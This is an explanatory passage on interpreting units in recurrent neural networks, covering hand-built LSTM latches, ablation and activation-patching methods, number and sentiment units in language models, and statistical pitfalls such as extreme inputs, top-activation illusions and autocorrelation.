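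Two readers took the analysis further in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One looked at what units 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the other units before the next number arrives. This input is close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest arrived. The fit has an R² of 0.992, though nearer 0.95 for some subsets. It agrees with the equation for unit 6, since unit 2 holds the second-largest number if the largest has just arrived, and the largest number otherwise. The formula also covers unit 8, which the equations above don't. The reader hadn't worked out how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

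The other reader focused on that problem. The hidden state moves along a spiral as the steps pass, and the output weights convert its angle into a position. A shift about a quarter as large distinguishes sequences in which the largest number came first from those in which the second-largest did. So the network seems to combine a few units that have clear meanings with a kind of clock spread over many units. Removing almost any unit greatly reduced accuracy.

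In the thread, ARC asked whether this account could produce an estimate of the network's accuracy. The reader then worked out which units are above zero at each step. Once those are known, every step is linear, and the whole sequence is a product of matrices. But this calculation includes only the two largest inputs. The reader had found that the network makes no errors when the other eight inputs are zero, so its 4.7 per cent of errors must come from those eight, and an estimate would have to include them.

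ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports later progress on networks without recurrence. For networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 units, its method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. The method starts by treating the activations as normally distributed and then corrects for small departures. However, training can produce much larger departures, such as a unit that is exactly zero except at new maxima. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC writes that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem involving such structure. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director gives a less than 50 per cent chance that explanations are not much harder to find than the networks themselves.

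Larger networks can be partly explained when their weights repeat. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The network applies the same weights at every square of the board, so each channel is a grid of units that do the same job. In some channels, a high value at a square means that a box there will later be pushed in a particular direction. These units represent events that haven't happened yet, and the paper uses the weights between the channels to explain part of how the network plans.

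### A latch built by hand

Unit 2 stores a number because the weight from the unit to itself is close to 1. An LSTM can do the same with its gates, and the gates also let it erase the number on cue. Here are weights for a cell that is on inside quotation marks, like the one that Karpathy and colleagues found. The text uses straight marks, so the same character opens and closes a quotation. Let q be 1 at a quotation mark and 0 at any other character:

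```
f(t) = σ( 10 − 20·q(t) )                     forget gate
i(t) = σ( −10 + 20·q(t) − 40·h(t−1) )        input gate
c̃(t) = tanh( 3·q(t) )                        candidate
o(t) = σ( 10 )                               output gate
```

The table follows the cell through a short quotation, with a space on either side.

| Character | space | " | N | o | " | space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
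| Input gate | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Candidate | 0 | 0.995 | 0 | 0 | 0.995 | 0 |
| Cell state | 0 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hidden state | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The candidate is the same at both marks, but the input gate's −40·h(t−1) term differs. At the opening mark, h(t−1) is zero, so the gate's total is −10 + 20 = 10 and it opens. At the closing mark, h(t−1) is 0.76, which lowers the total to about −20 and keeps the gate shut. The forget gate closes at both marks, so the closing mark clears the cell without writing a new value.

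A cell like this has the wrong value after an unmatched quotation mark. The inch sign in 6", for example, turns it on, and its value stays wrong until the next unmatched mark. Printed novels cause the same problem when a speech runs over several paragraphs, because each paragraph starts with an opening mark but only the last ends with a closing one. A researcher could use such passages to check whether a trained cell simply switches at every mark.

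Replacing the 10 in the forget gate with a smaller number would shorten the cell's memory. With 6, only 57 per cent of the value would remain after 230 characters.

A cell can also hold a value for a long time with a much lower forget gate if it keeps renewing it. Suppose that the text has separate opening and closing marks, and let a and b be 1 when they occur:

```
f(t) = σ( 2.2 − 12·(a(t) + b(t)) )
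i(t) = σ( −2.2 + 12·(a(t) + b(t)) )
c̃(t) = tanh( 3·h(t−1) + 10·a(t) − 10·b(t) )
```

With the output gate open, the cell goes to about 1 at an opening mark and −1 at a closing mark. Between marks, the forget gate is 0.90 and the input gate is 0.10, so at every step the cell loses a tenth of its value and gains a tenth of the candidate. The candidate has the same sign as the cell, and the loss and gain balance when the cell is at 0.98 or −0.98. If a disturbance lowers the cell from 0.98 to 0.5, it climbs back. The cell can therefore hold either value indefinitely, so the forget gate alone doesn't show how long a cell's memory lasts.

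### Why would training produce selective units?

A single unit can detect an event, but training won't necessarily produce such a unit. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's output and doesn't directly reward units whose function people can name.

One explanation is that the task requires a signal at a particular moment. *Neural networks simulating short-term memory of two inputs with varying commonality* describes earlier recurrent networks that had to store an input whenever a separate pulse arrived and hold it until the next pulse. Some units had lasting activity proportional to the stored value, some were active only during the pulse, and others combined the two. Units 2 and 4 divide the task of storing a maximum in much the same way.

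In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), the psychologists Bowers, Vankov, Damian and Davis offer a more general reason, which is that a network may have to keep several things in memory at once. Suppose that four units represent four words with these patterns:

| Word | Pattern |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| C | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| D | 0, 1, 0, 1 |

Each pattern can be identified on its own, but A and B add up to 1, 1, 1, 1, and so do C and D, so a network that stores the sum can't distinguish the two pairs. This is called the superposition catastrophe. If each word has its own unit instead, every combination of words has a different sum. Psychologists trained a recurrent network to hold several words at once and found units that responded to a single letter or word. The network developed more of these units when it had to hold more words at once.

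In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) tested the idea with a network of 200 hidden units that read a list of words and then repeated it in order. Each word had one of ten beginnings, one of ten vowels and one of ten endings, so there were 1,000 possible words. They trained the network on either 30 or 300 of these words, either one at a time or in lists of up to nine, and recorded every unit's response to all 1,000. A unit's selectivity for a letter was its lowest activation for any word with the letter minus its highest activation for any word without it.

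| Training | Units with selectivity above 0.1 in size |
|---|---|
| 30 words, one at a time | 0 |
| 300 words, one at a time | 0 |
| 30 words, in lists | 0 |
| 300 words, in lists | 33, for 23 of the 30 letters |

Unit 18, for instance, was near 1 for every word with a "k" and near 0 for every other word. Five repetitions gave the same pattern, with an average of 24 selective units in the last condition and none in the others. The network trained on lists from 300 words could also repeat words it had never seen, but the one trained on lists from 30 words almost always failed to. Bowers and colleagues think that with 30 words, a network can resolve an ambiguous blend by guessing the most likely familiar words, but that with 300, too many combinations fit the same blend, so the network needs separate units for the letters.

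The four conditions also differed in the amount of training. The network with selective units had 15 million training trials, the other list network had 3 million, and the networks that saw one word at a time had at most one million. Some of the difference may come from longer training, because units with clear meanings can appear late. The unit for the teammate's flag did so in the game Jaderberg and colleagues studied.

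The selective units weren't always necessary either. When Bowers and colleagues removed, one at a time, the units that switched on for a letter, the network failed on 25 per cent of the words with that letter and on almost none of the others. Removing a unit for "i" with a selectivity of 0.99 did no harm, but removing another with a selectivity of 0.42 made the network fail on every word with an "i". These tests used single words, which don't cause ambiguous blends, so removing the same units might do more damage when the network has to repeat a list.

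A more basic objection is that distributed codes can sometimes hold several items too. The network trained on lists from 30 words had no selective units, yet it repeated lists of six familiar words as accurately as the other list network. Cer and O'Reilly describe another solution, in which each unit responds to several combinations of features, such as "triangle-shaped and green". The whole set of active units shows which features belong together, though no single unit identifies an object. Gaskell found a strict limit on how many distributed patterns a network can represent in parallel, but a network that tracks only a few events at once might never reach it.

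Selective units also appear in networks that have no blends to avoid. Gale and colleagues mention reports of them in networks that generate images, and *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) found them in simple networks with no recurrent memory. Gale and colleagues found no units that met their strict standard in image classifiers, which handle one image at a time. This fits the argument about blends, but they point out that the classifiers were also much larger than the recurrent networks in the psychologists' experiments.

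### Functions that act on each unit separately

Another reason is that the function g, such as ReLU or tanh, acts on each unit separately. Without g, every step would be linear, and no choice of units would be special: one could rotate the hidden state so that every unit became a mixture of several things, change the weights to undo the rotation, and get exactly the same output. With g, the rotation can't be undone this way, because rotating the state before applying g gives a different result from rotating it afterwards.

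The network that tracks maxima shows why this can favour a detector. The larger of the new number and the old maximum changes slope where the two are equal. A ReLU unit's output changes slope only where its total input crosses zero. To compute the maximum exactly in one step, the network therefore needs at least one unit that switches on or off where the new number equals the old maximum. Unit 4 switches on there, and unit 7 switches off.

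An LSTM's gates also make it simpler to store each condition in its own cell. Suppose that two cells store the mixtures a + b and a − b from the earlier example, where a is now 1 while a user is logged in and b is 1 while a file transfer is running. When both are 1, the cells hold 2 and 0. If the user signs out, the cells should change to 1 and −1, but a forget gate can only multiply the 0, which leaves it at 0. The network would have to compute a correction and write it through the input gate. If each condition had its own cell, the network would only have to close the login cell's forget gate.

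Some of the earlier results fit this argument. Hintze and colleagues found that stored signals stayed in place more reliably in GRUs and LSTMs than in simple networks, and Hahn and Baroni found their best units for word ends in LSTMs. But these networks differ in more than their gates, so the comparisons are only suggestive.

The argument is weaker for tanh units with small values, because tanh is almost a straight line near zero (tanh of 0.1 is 0.0997). A network that keeps its activations small can mix its units nearly as freely as a linear one. Even with ReLU, ten units could switch at the same point and each carry a tenth of the signal. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* notes that a network can keep its features at right angles to each other without lining them up with units. Anthropic found that small networks could compute the absolute values of more features than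 they had units, with some interference, as long as few features were present at once.

*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) compared thousands of recurrent networks trained on memory and decision-making tasks and found that networks trained on the same task can perform equally well but work in very different ways internally. ARC's units 2 and 4 come from one trained network, but ARC has also released five others with the same design and task. Checking their weights for a similar pair would show whether training regularly produces a unit that detects new maxima.

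## Does the network use the units that detect events?

In ARC's small network, the weights show that unit 4 passes every increase in the maximum to unit 2, so the network clearly uses it. Most networks have too many connections for anyone to follow a signal this way, so a researcher has to change the unit's value while the network runs and see what happens to the output.

### Changing a unit's value

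Suppose that a network predicts the next message in a server log, and that one of its units jumps at logins. A researcher can intervene in three ways:

| Intervention | What the researcher does | What a change in the output suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | holds the unit at zero or at its mean during a login | the network needs the unit's signal |
| Clamping | holds the unit at its usual login value when nobody has logged in | the unit's signal is enough to imitate a login |
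| Copying | runs the network on two logs, one with a login and one without, and moves the unit's value from one run to the other | either of these, depending on the direction |

If the researcher copies the unit's value from the run without a login into the run with one, and the network stops predicting the messages that usually follow a login, the unit was necessary. If copying in the opposite direction makes the network predict those messages, the unit was sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls these tests "noising" and "denoising".

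The effect of ablating a unit depends on the value it is set to. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, point out that setting a unit to zero doesn't necessarily switch its function off. For example, a unit might be 1 while a user is logged in and −1 otherwise. The later layers never received a zero from this unit in training, and any damage may come from that. Setting the unit to its mean is no better if users are logged in half of the time, because the mean is also zero. If they are logged in for 1 per cent of the time, the mean is −0.98, which the later layers will treat as "not logged in".

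*On the importance of single directions for generalization* found that holding units at their means damaged image classifiers more than holding them at zero. The units in those classifiers are never negative and are often exactly zero, so zero was probably the more natural value. But *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, warns that setting activations to zero generally takes a network outside its normal states. Copying a value from a second run has a milder version of this problem, because the unit did take that value in a real run, but perhaps never together with the other units' current values. The choice of the second run matters too, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) gives tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting the input make a model behave abnormally.

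In an LSTM, the researcher also has to choose whether to zero the hidden state or the cell state. Zeroing the hidden state for one step hides the memory from the rest of the network, but the cell state keeps it and can bring it back at the next step. Zeroing the hidden state can also change what the cell stores. In the quotation latch built by hand, the input gate stays shut at the closing mark only because the hidden state was 0.76 one step earlier. Zeroing the hidden state just before that mark opens the gate, so the cell writes a new 0.995 and the unit stays on after the quotation has ended.

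When ablating a unit changes nothing, the network may have another unit that serves as a backup. Suppose that units A and B are both 1 after a login, and that the network predicts a welcome message whenever A + B is above 0.5. Removing either unit leaves a total of 1, so the network still predicts the message. The prediction stops only when both units are removed, so someone who tests one unit at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

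When a component is removed, other parts of the network can also compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model (a layer that moves information between words), another attention layer increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in many later layers of several models, though it was incomplete and noisy. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) mentions that researchers can find backups by removing the main components and then looking for others whose removal now does more damage.

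### Two units for singular and plural

The most thorough tests of single units in an LSTM concern grammar. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied a network with two layers of 650 units, trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb must agree with "boys", although "car" is closer. The network therefore needs something like a latch that is set by the subject and holds its number, singular or plural, until the verb.

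They generated 600 sentences of each type and counted how often the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They then repeated the test with each of the 1,300 units set to zero, one at a time. Only setting unit 776 or unit 988 to zero consistently brought accuracy close to chance (50 per cent) in the hard sentences, where the two nouns differ in number. A dash in the table marks a loss of accuracy of less than 10 per cent.

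| Sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| the boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| the boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7 | – | 82 |
| the boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
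| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| sentences from real text | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

With 600 sentences, an accuracy near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points, so a fall from 92 to 48 per cent is too large to be chance, even with 1,300 units tested. Zeroing unit 776 does serious damage only when the subject is plural, and zeroing unit 988 only when it is singular, so the damage doesn't come from disrupting the whole network. Lakretz and colleagues therefore call 776 the plural unit and 988 the singular unit.

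The recordings fit this account. Each unit's input gate opens when the subject has the grammatical number that the unit tracks, then closes, while its forget gate stays high until the verb. Its outgoing weights also separate singular verb forms from plural ones.

The network still handles the easy sentences because other units also carry the number for a short time. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from the rest of the network when the subject appeared, and then applied it to later words. It worked for several words, but its answers reversed at the second noun because these other units had switched to the number of the latest noun. The researchers identified ten of these units, and removing all ten hurt performance on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of the same size.

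So without the plural unit, the network still has a number signal after "the boys near the car", but the signal is wrong. The accuracy of 48 per cent probably reflects a conflict between this signal and a general preference for forms like "greet", which are more common in English because they also serve as infinitives. The same conflict may explain some errors of the intact network. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the two long-range units nearly always held the correct number, even when the network chose the wrong verb.

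Something also has to open and close these units' gates at the right words. To find it, the researchers used regression to predict from the network's units how many phrases were still open at each word. The regression on all the units had an R² of 0.85, and a few units had unusually large weights. Removing those few together made the network worse at sentences with a noun between the subject and verb, although one of the five comparisons narrowly missed statistical significance.

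The activation of unit 1150, one of the group, rises between the subject and its verb and drops right after the verb, even when another clause separates them. Its weights into the forget gates of the plural and singular units are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its weights into their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below it. While unit 1150 is positive, it therefore pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which keeps the stored grammatical number and blocks the number of "car".

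The weights and recordings support this link more than the ablations do. Lakretz and colleagues removed 1,300 units one at a time, including unit 1150, and only the two number units had an exceptional effect when removed. Perhaps other units can also control the gates. A more direct test would hold unit 1150 at zero after the subject and check whether the second noun overwrites the number.

### Setting the number by hand

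De Cao and colleagues tried to change the verb in the same network by setting as few units as possible. They replaced the hidden state h with

ĥ = (1 − m) ⊙ h + m ⊙ b

where m is 1 for the units to change and 0 for the rest, and b holds the new values. They trained m and b to make the wrong verb form more likely, with a penalty on the number of units and another on changes to the network's other predictions. When they applied the new values at every step, they reversed the network's choice in 99.3 per cent of cases with an average of 3.3 units. Without the second penalty they succeeded about as often, but the average disturbance to other predictions was nearly three times as large (0.208 instead of 0.075, measured as a KL divergence). When they changed the hidden state only at the subject, they needed five units and succeeded in 88.8 per cent of cases.

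When the search made changes at every step, units 776, 79 and 498 appeared in all 25 runs, and unit 988 appeared in 11. Units 79 and 498 had not stood out when Lakretz's group removed units one at a time, so small groups of units can control the verb in ways that single ablations miss.

The experiment shows that these units can control the verb, but at values they may rarely reach by themselves. For unit 776, the search found values of −1.00 for one direction of the change and 0.52 for the other. A hidden state's lower limit is −1, and a unit gets close to it only when its output gate is open and its cell state is strongly negative. Copying values from real plural sentences into singular ones would better test what the units normally do.

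Number units appear in more than one network. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) examined 20 Italian networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers ranked each network's units by how much damage removing each one alone caused, then removed the top one, the top two, and so on up to ten. When a plural subject was followed by a singular noun, every network's accuracy fell to chance after the loss of three units or fewer. After further losses, the networks chose the singular most of the time. The top-ranked unit showed the latch-like pattern in 19 of the 20 networks, and in seven of these it stored singular and plural as opposite signs. Grammatical gender depended on similarly few units, and accuracy was close to chance after three were removed.

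If so few units carry grammatical number, a network should have trouble storing it for two nouns at once. In "the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids", it has to keep track of the number of "son" until it reaches "avoids" and the number of "girl" until it reaches "loves". Lakretz and colleagues predicted that the network would handle the outer verb but fail on the inner one, and it did fall below chance on the inner verb. Italian speakers also made more mistakes there but stayed above chance. Because the researchers used the units to predict a failure they hadn't yet seen, this is stronger evidence that the network uses them than another matching recording would be.

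### The sentiment unit

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The training used no labels for positive or negative reviews. They then ran the network over film reviews, took the cell state at the end of each one, and trained a linear classifier on these values to predict whether the review was positive or negative. The classifier with all 4,096 units classified 92.88 per cent of the reviews correctly, and a threshold on a single unit classified 92.30 per cent correctly.

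The two accuracies could be just as close if hundreds of other units carried the same information, so the small difference doesn't support Radford and colleagues' conclusion that this one number holds almost all the network's information about sentiment.

Radford and colleagues also had the network write reviews while they fixed the unit at 1 or −1 for every step. The network wrote text such as "Best hammock ever!" at 1 and "A waste of time and money." at −1. This clamping experiment shows that the unit influences what the network writes. The control isn't complete, because some of the negative reviews contain positive sentences. Radford and colleagues suggest this may reflect the training data, where five-star reviews outnumber one-star reviews by more than five to one. They print a handful of samples and don't count how often the text matches the setting. As with the number units, they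 chose values at the ends of the range.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, asked how much a classifier loses without the unit. They used the published network and retrained the classifier each time, on three sets of short reviews and one of long film reviews:

| Units given to the classifier | Short film reviews (SST) | Short film reviews (MR) | Product reviews | Long film reviews |
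|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Leaving out the sentiment unit lowers accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and on one dataset accuracy rises slightly. Of 1,000 classifiers, each trained on 100 randomly chosen units, most beat the sentiment unit alone. A random set of 100 units includes the sentiment unit only about one time in 41, so other units must hold plenty of information about sentiment.

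However, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier's input. While the network read each review, the unit could still pass its signal to the others at every step. Their result shows that the information is present elsewhere at the end of a review, but not that the network could have put it there without the sentiment unit. To test that, someone would have to hold the unit at a neutral value throughout the review, then train a classifier on the remaining units and check whether the network predicts opinionated words less well.

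They also found that the final state depends heavily on the last few words. When they added "Wonderful" to the end of every short film review in SST, accuracy with all the units fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent. One extra word made little difference to long reviews, but ten copies lowered accuracy to 50.30 per cent. This fits the recordings by Radford and colleagues, in which the unit follows the sentiment of the current passage more than that of the whole review.

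Training on sentiment labels doesn't have to produce a readable unit. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) found that positive and negative words moved the whole hidden state in opposite directions along a line, while most single units had no clear meaning.

### Selective units that a network can lose

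The debate about whether selective units matter began largely with image classifiers. In 2018, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* compared each unit's selectivity for one class of image with how much removing the unit harmed the network's performance. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation was only 0.095. In a network for small photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers. Networks that had memorised random labels depended more on single units than networks that had learned real categories. The paper concludes that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading.

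Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found the same weak link to overall accuracy but also looked at each class separately. One unit in a network that recognises 365 kinds of place responded to beds. Removing it lowered the overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit for waterfalls cost the waterfall class 50 points. In the last convolutional layer, removing a single unit cost some class more than 10 points for over half of the units. (Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates such figures a little, but the damaged classes matched what the units responded to.)

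Overall accuracy can easily hide the effect of removing a unit that detects a rare event. Suppose that logins make up 100 of the 10,000 steps in a log, and that a network always predicts the step after a login correctly, but never does once its login unit is removed. Its overall accuracy falls by just one percentage point. Similarly, removing the singular unit found by Lakretz and colleagues did not greatly hurt performance on sentences from real text, which are mostly easier. The unit's role became clear only in sentences that needed it.

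An ablation also tests only the finished network, so, as *Selectivity considered harmful* points out, it can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important during the first passes through the training data. A unit that the trained network can do without may therefore have been useful earlier.

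State-space models are recurrent networks with a linear update rule. More recently, in *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained such models to judge which of three signals had lasted longest, with a delay after each of the first two. Ten trained models were right 88.1 per cent of the time on average. During the delays, 21.0 per cent of the units behaved like "time cells", brain cells that are each active at a particular moment in a delay, and the activity of 61.8 per cent rose or fell steadily. The time cells fired one after another and seemed to mark the passing of time.

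When Lu and colleagues removed single units from a 50-unit model, no removal did significant damage. The two units whose removal lowered accuracy most, 35 and 40, weren't part of the sequence of time cells, so a researcher who chose units by their striking responses would have missed them.

Removing units in groups gave a different result. The units in these models oscillate at different speeds. Accuracy stayed high after the researchers removed about 20 of the fastest units, but it dropped immediately when they started with the slowest. The model therefore seems to rely on its slow units. These include the time cells, but also the units whose activity steadily rises or falls, so the test doesn't isolate the time cells.

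Removing single units did little, probably because the slow units overlap so much that the output barely depends on any one of them. Self-repair can't explain the result, because each unit in this layer follows its own rule without input from the others, so the others don't change when one is removed. Models that started from random values had hardly any time cells and were still right about 87 per cent of the time, so the task doesn't require time cells.

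### What has been tested on measured data?

The researchers who found units for sharp turns, router logins, snow and changes of load didn't switch any of them off. Hasani and colleagues removed single cells from networks, including some trained on measured data. In their network for stock prices, the cells that rose and fell most strongly in response to an artificial step tended to matter most, but that ranking doesn't show which events the cells detect in real prices. Researchers have also ablated sparse features in the forecasting model Chronos, though each feature combines many units. It is still an open question whether networks use the single units that detect events in measured data.

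The GPS units of Dong and colleagues would be a good place to start. A researcher would first list the sharp turns in trips that the network had not seen. The network's only output is a guess at the driver, so the researcher also has to predict how artificially changing a unit's activation should affect that guess. If the network uses the unit to recognise driving styles, raising its activation should favour drivers who often turn sharply, and lowering it should favour the others. The researcher can measure how often each of the 1,000 drivers turns sharply in the training trips, then check whether the change in each driver's score follows that rate.

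The new values should come from real driving. One could pair two segments by the same driver at similar speeds, one with a sharp turn and one without, and swap the unit's values between them. The second recurrent layer passes on only its final vector, so swapping only the final value tests the unit's direct effect on the guess. Swapping the values at every frame also lets the change spread to the other 99 units. If the unit adds up turns over the whole segment, setting it to zero would erase all of them at once, even though zero is a possible value for these units, which can't be negative.

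The researcher should measure accuracy separately on the segments with sharp turns, as with the logins, and should also make equally large changes to other units in the layer, since any disturbance may change the guess. If removing the turn unit alone has no effect, the researcher should remove it together with the units whose activity tracks it most closely. If the guesses still don't change, the network probably doesn't use these units' information about turns to identify drivers, even if the turn unit responds to turns reliably.

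## When is an apparent event detector an artefact?

Switching a unit off is worthwhile only if the unit detects the event. An ordinary unit can look like a detector for several reasons, most of which are easier to check than the effect of switching it off.

### GPS jumps and other extreme inputs

In the driving study by Dong and colleagues, the five segments that activated one unit most all contained a sudden jump in the car's position. The network uses ReLU units, which have no upper limit, so an enormous input can produce an enormous activation. Suppose that a unit has a weight of 10 on the rate of turning and only 0.01 on speed:

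h = ReLU( 10 · turning + 0.01 · speed )

| Input | Turning (radians per second) | Speed (metres per second) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, straight road | 0 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Sharp turn | 0.5 | 5 | 5.05 |
| GPS position jumps 5 kilometres | 0 | 5,000 | 50 |

In ordinary driving, this unit is a good turn detector. But if the data contain five such jumps, they will be its top five activations, and a researcher who looks only at those will call the unit a detector of GPS failures. Any positive weight on speed has this effect if the jumps are large enough. Here, a jump of just over 500 metres in one second ranks above the sharp turn. A tanh unit has the same problem even though its output can't exceed 1, because the ranking depends only on which activation is larger. It would give 0.9999 for the sharp turn and 1.0000 for the jump.

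In the real network, a GPS jump changes speed, acceleration and the differences in both, so it inflates many of the 28 numbers that describe them. If a single layer had random weights, positive and negative equally often, the weighted sum of these huge numbers would be positive in about half of its units. GPS jumps would then be the top samples for about 50 out of 100 units, without any training.

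Dong and colleagues show two other units, whose top segments are sharp turns and straight roads, so jumps don't dominate every unit in the layer. The GPS unit may still only add up speeds and accelerations. A true detector of GPS failures would respond about equally to jumps of 500 metres and 50 kilometres, while a unit that adds up speeds would respond about 100 times as strongly to the longer jump. Plotting activation against jump size would distinguish the two. A researcher could also cap every speed at, say, 60 metres per second and see which segments then activate the unit most.

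Extreme inputs also fill many of the places on top-activation lists in large networks. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the 768 neurons in the last layer of Google's language model BERT. For each neuron, they listed the ten questions that activated it most, out of 164,246 from the website Quora. The 1 per cent of questions least like the others filled 48 per cent of the places. One question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons.

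### What the top of the list leaves out

Removing the odd questions didn't solve the problem Bolukbasi and colleagues were investigating. Neuron 221's top questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list suggests a clear concept, but the concept is different for each source.

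To find out how common this was, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set was random. Two annotators judged each set:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets judged | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

A random direction is a mixture of all the neurons with random weights, so nothing in training gives it a meaning. Its top sentences still looked meaningful, because BERT places similar sentences near each other and the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to be neighbours. A recognisable pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the neuron is more meaningful than a random direction. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

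Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from band to band. In the Quora questions, this happened for 27.8 per cent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. In all four datasets together, it happened for 1.9 per cent, still far more than chance would produce. Most of what a single dataset suggests about a neuron may therefore be true only of that dataset.

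Dong and colleagues could apply the same check to the driving network by sampling segments from several activation ranges and measuring how often sharp turns occur in each. They could also compare city trips with motorway trips. If the "sharp turn" unit responds mainly to slow driving, the motorway segments that activate it most may show traffic jams.

A selectivity score can mislead in the same way as a list of the inputs that activate a unit most. In one layer of the image network AlexNet, Gale and colleagues found that 1,487 of 2,239 units had a selectivity index above 0.9. Only 14 units had more than 90 per cent of their top 60 images in one category. Even in the best unit, only 8 per cent of a category's images had higher activations than every image from the other categories. Informedness, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, also overstated selectivity. The best score was 0.91,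 but because each category is rare, at least 96 per cent of the images above the threshold that maximised a unit's score belonged to other categories.

### How many matches come from luck?

A researcher who tests 100 units against 20 types of event makes 2,000 comparisons. If no unit is related to any event, about two pairs will still pass a test at p = 0.001, and the chance that at least one will pass is 86 per cent. Readers cannot tell this from a paper that shows only the best pair, so the paper should state how many units and events the researchers tested.

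The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the required p-value by the number of comparisons. For an overall error rate of 5 per cent, each pair would need p = 0.000025. Another approach is to count the matches. *Scale-free behavioral dynamics directly linked with scale-free cortical dynamics*, a study of brain recordings, compared each of 1,000 correlations with 1,000 versions in which one series had been shifted in time. About one correlation should be stronger than 999 of its shifted versions by luck, so the study required more than four. If the comparisons were independent, more than four would occur by luck only 0.4 per cent of the time. But units in a network often have similar activity, so when one matches an event by luck, others do too, and five lucky matches become much less unusual.

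### Slow units and slow events

These calculations assume that each p-value is correct, and for time series it often isn't. Ordinary tests treat every step as a new piece of evidence, although a slow series hardly changes from one step to the next. Suppose that a unit's neighbouring values have a correlation of a, the label's have a correlation of b, and both correlations fade geometrically over longer gaps. If the two series are unrelated, n steps are worth only about

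n (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

independent ones. With a = b = 0.99, 10,000 steps are worth about 100. A correlation of 0.2 between the unit and the label looks like 20 standard errors but is really only two.

Recurrent units are especially prone to this artefact because their memory makes them change slowly. If events occur at random times and last one step each, b is zero and even a very slow unit is not a problem. The risk is higher for lasting conditions, such as snow cover, and for events that come in bursts.

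In *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, Meijer (2021) made a deliberately absurd comparison between recordings of 40,010 neurons from 58 mice and the price of Bitcoin at the time. The correlation was statistically significant for 70.5 per cent of the neurons, and for 34.7 per cent after a Bonferroni correction. When he replaced the price with random numbers, it was significant for 4.9 per cent, close to the 5 per cent expected by chance. Firing rates and prices both drift slowly, and filtering out the slow part of the price removed many of the significant correlations.

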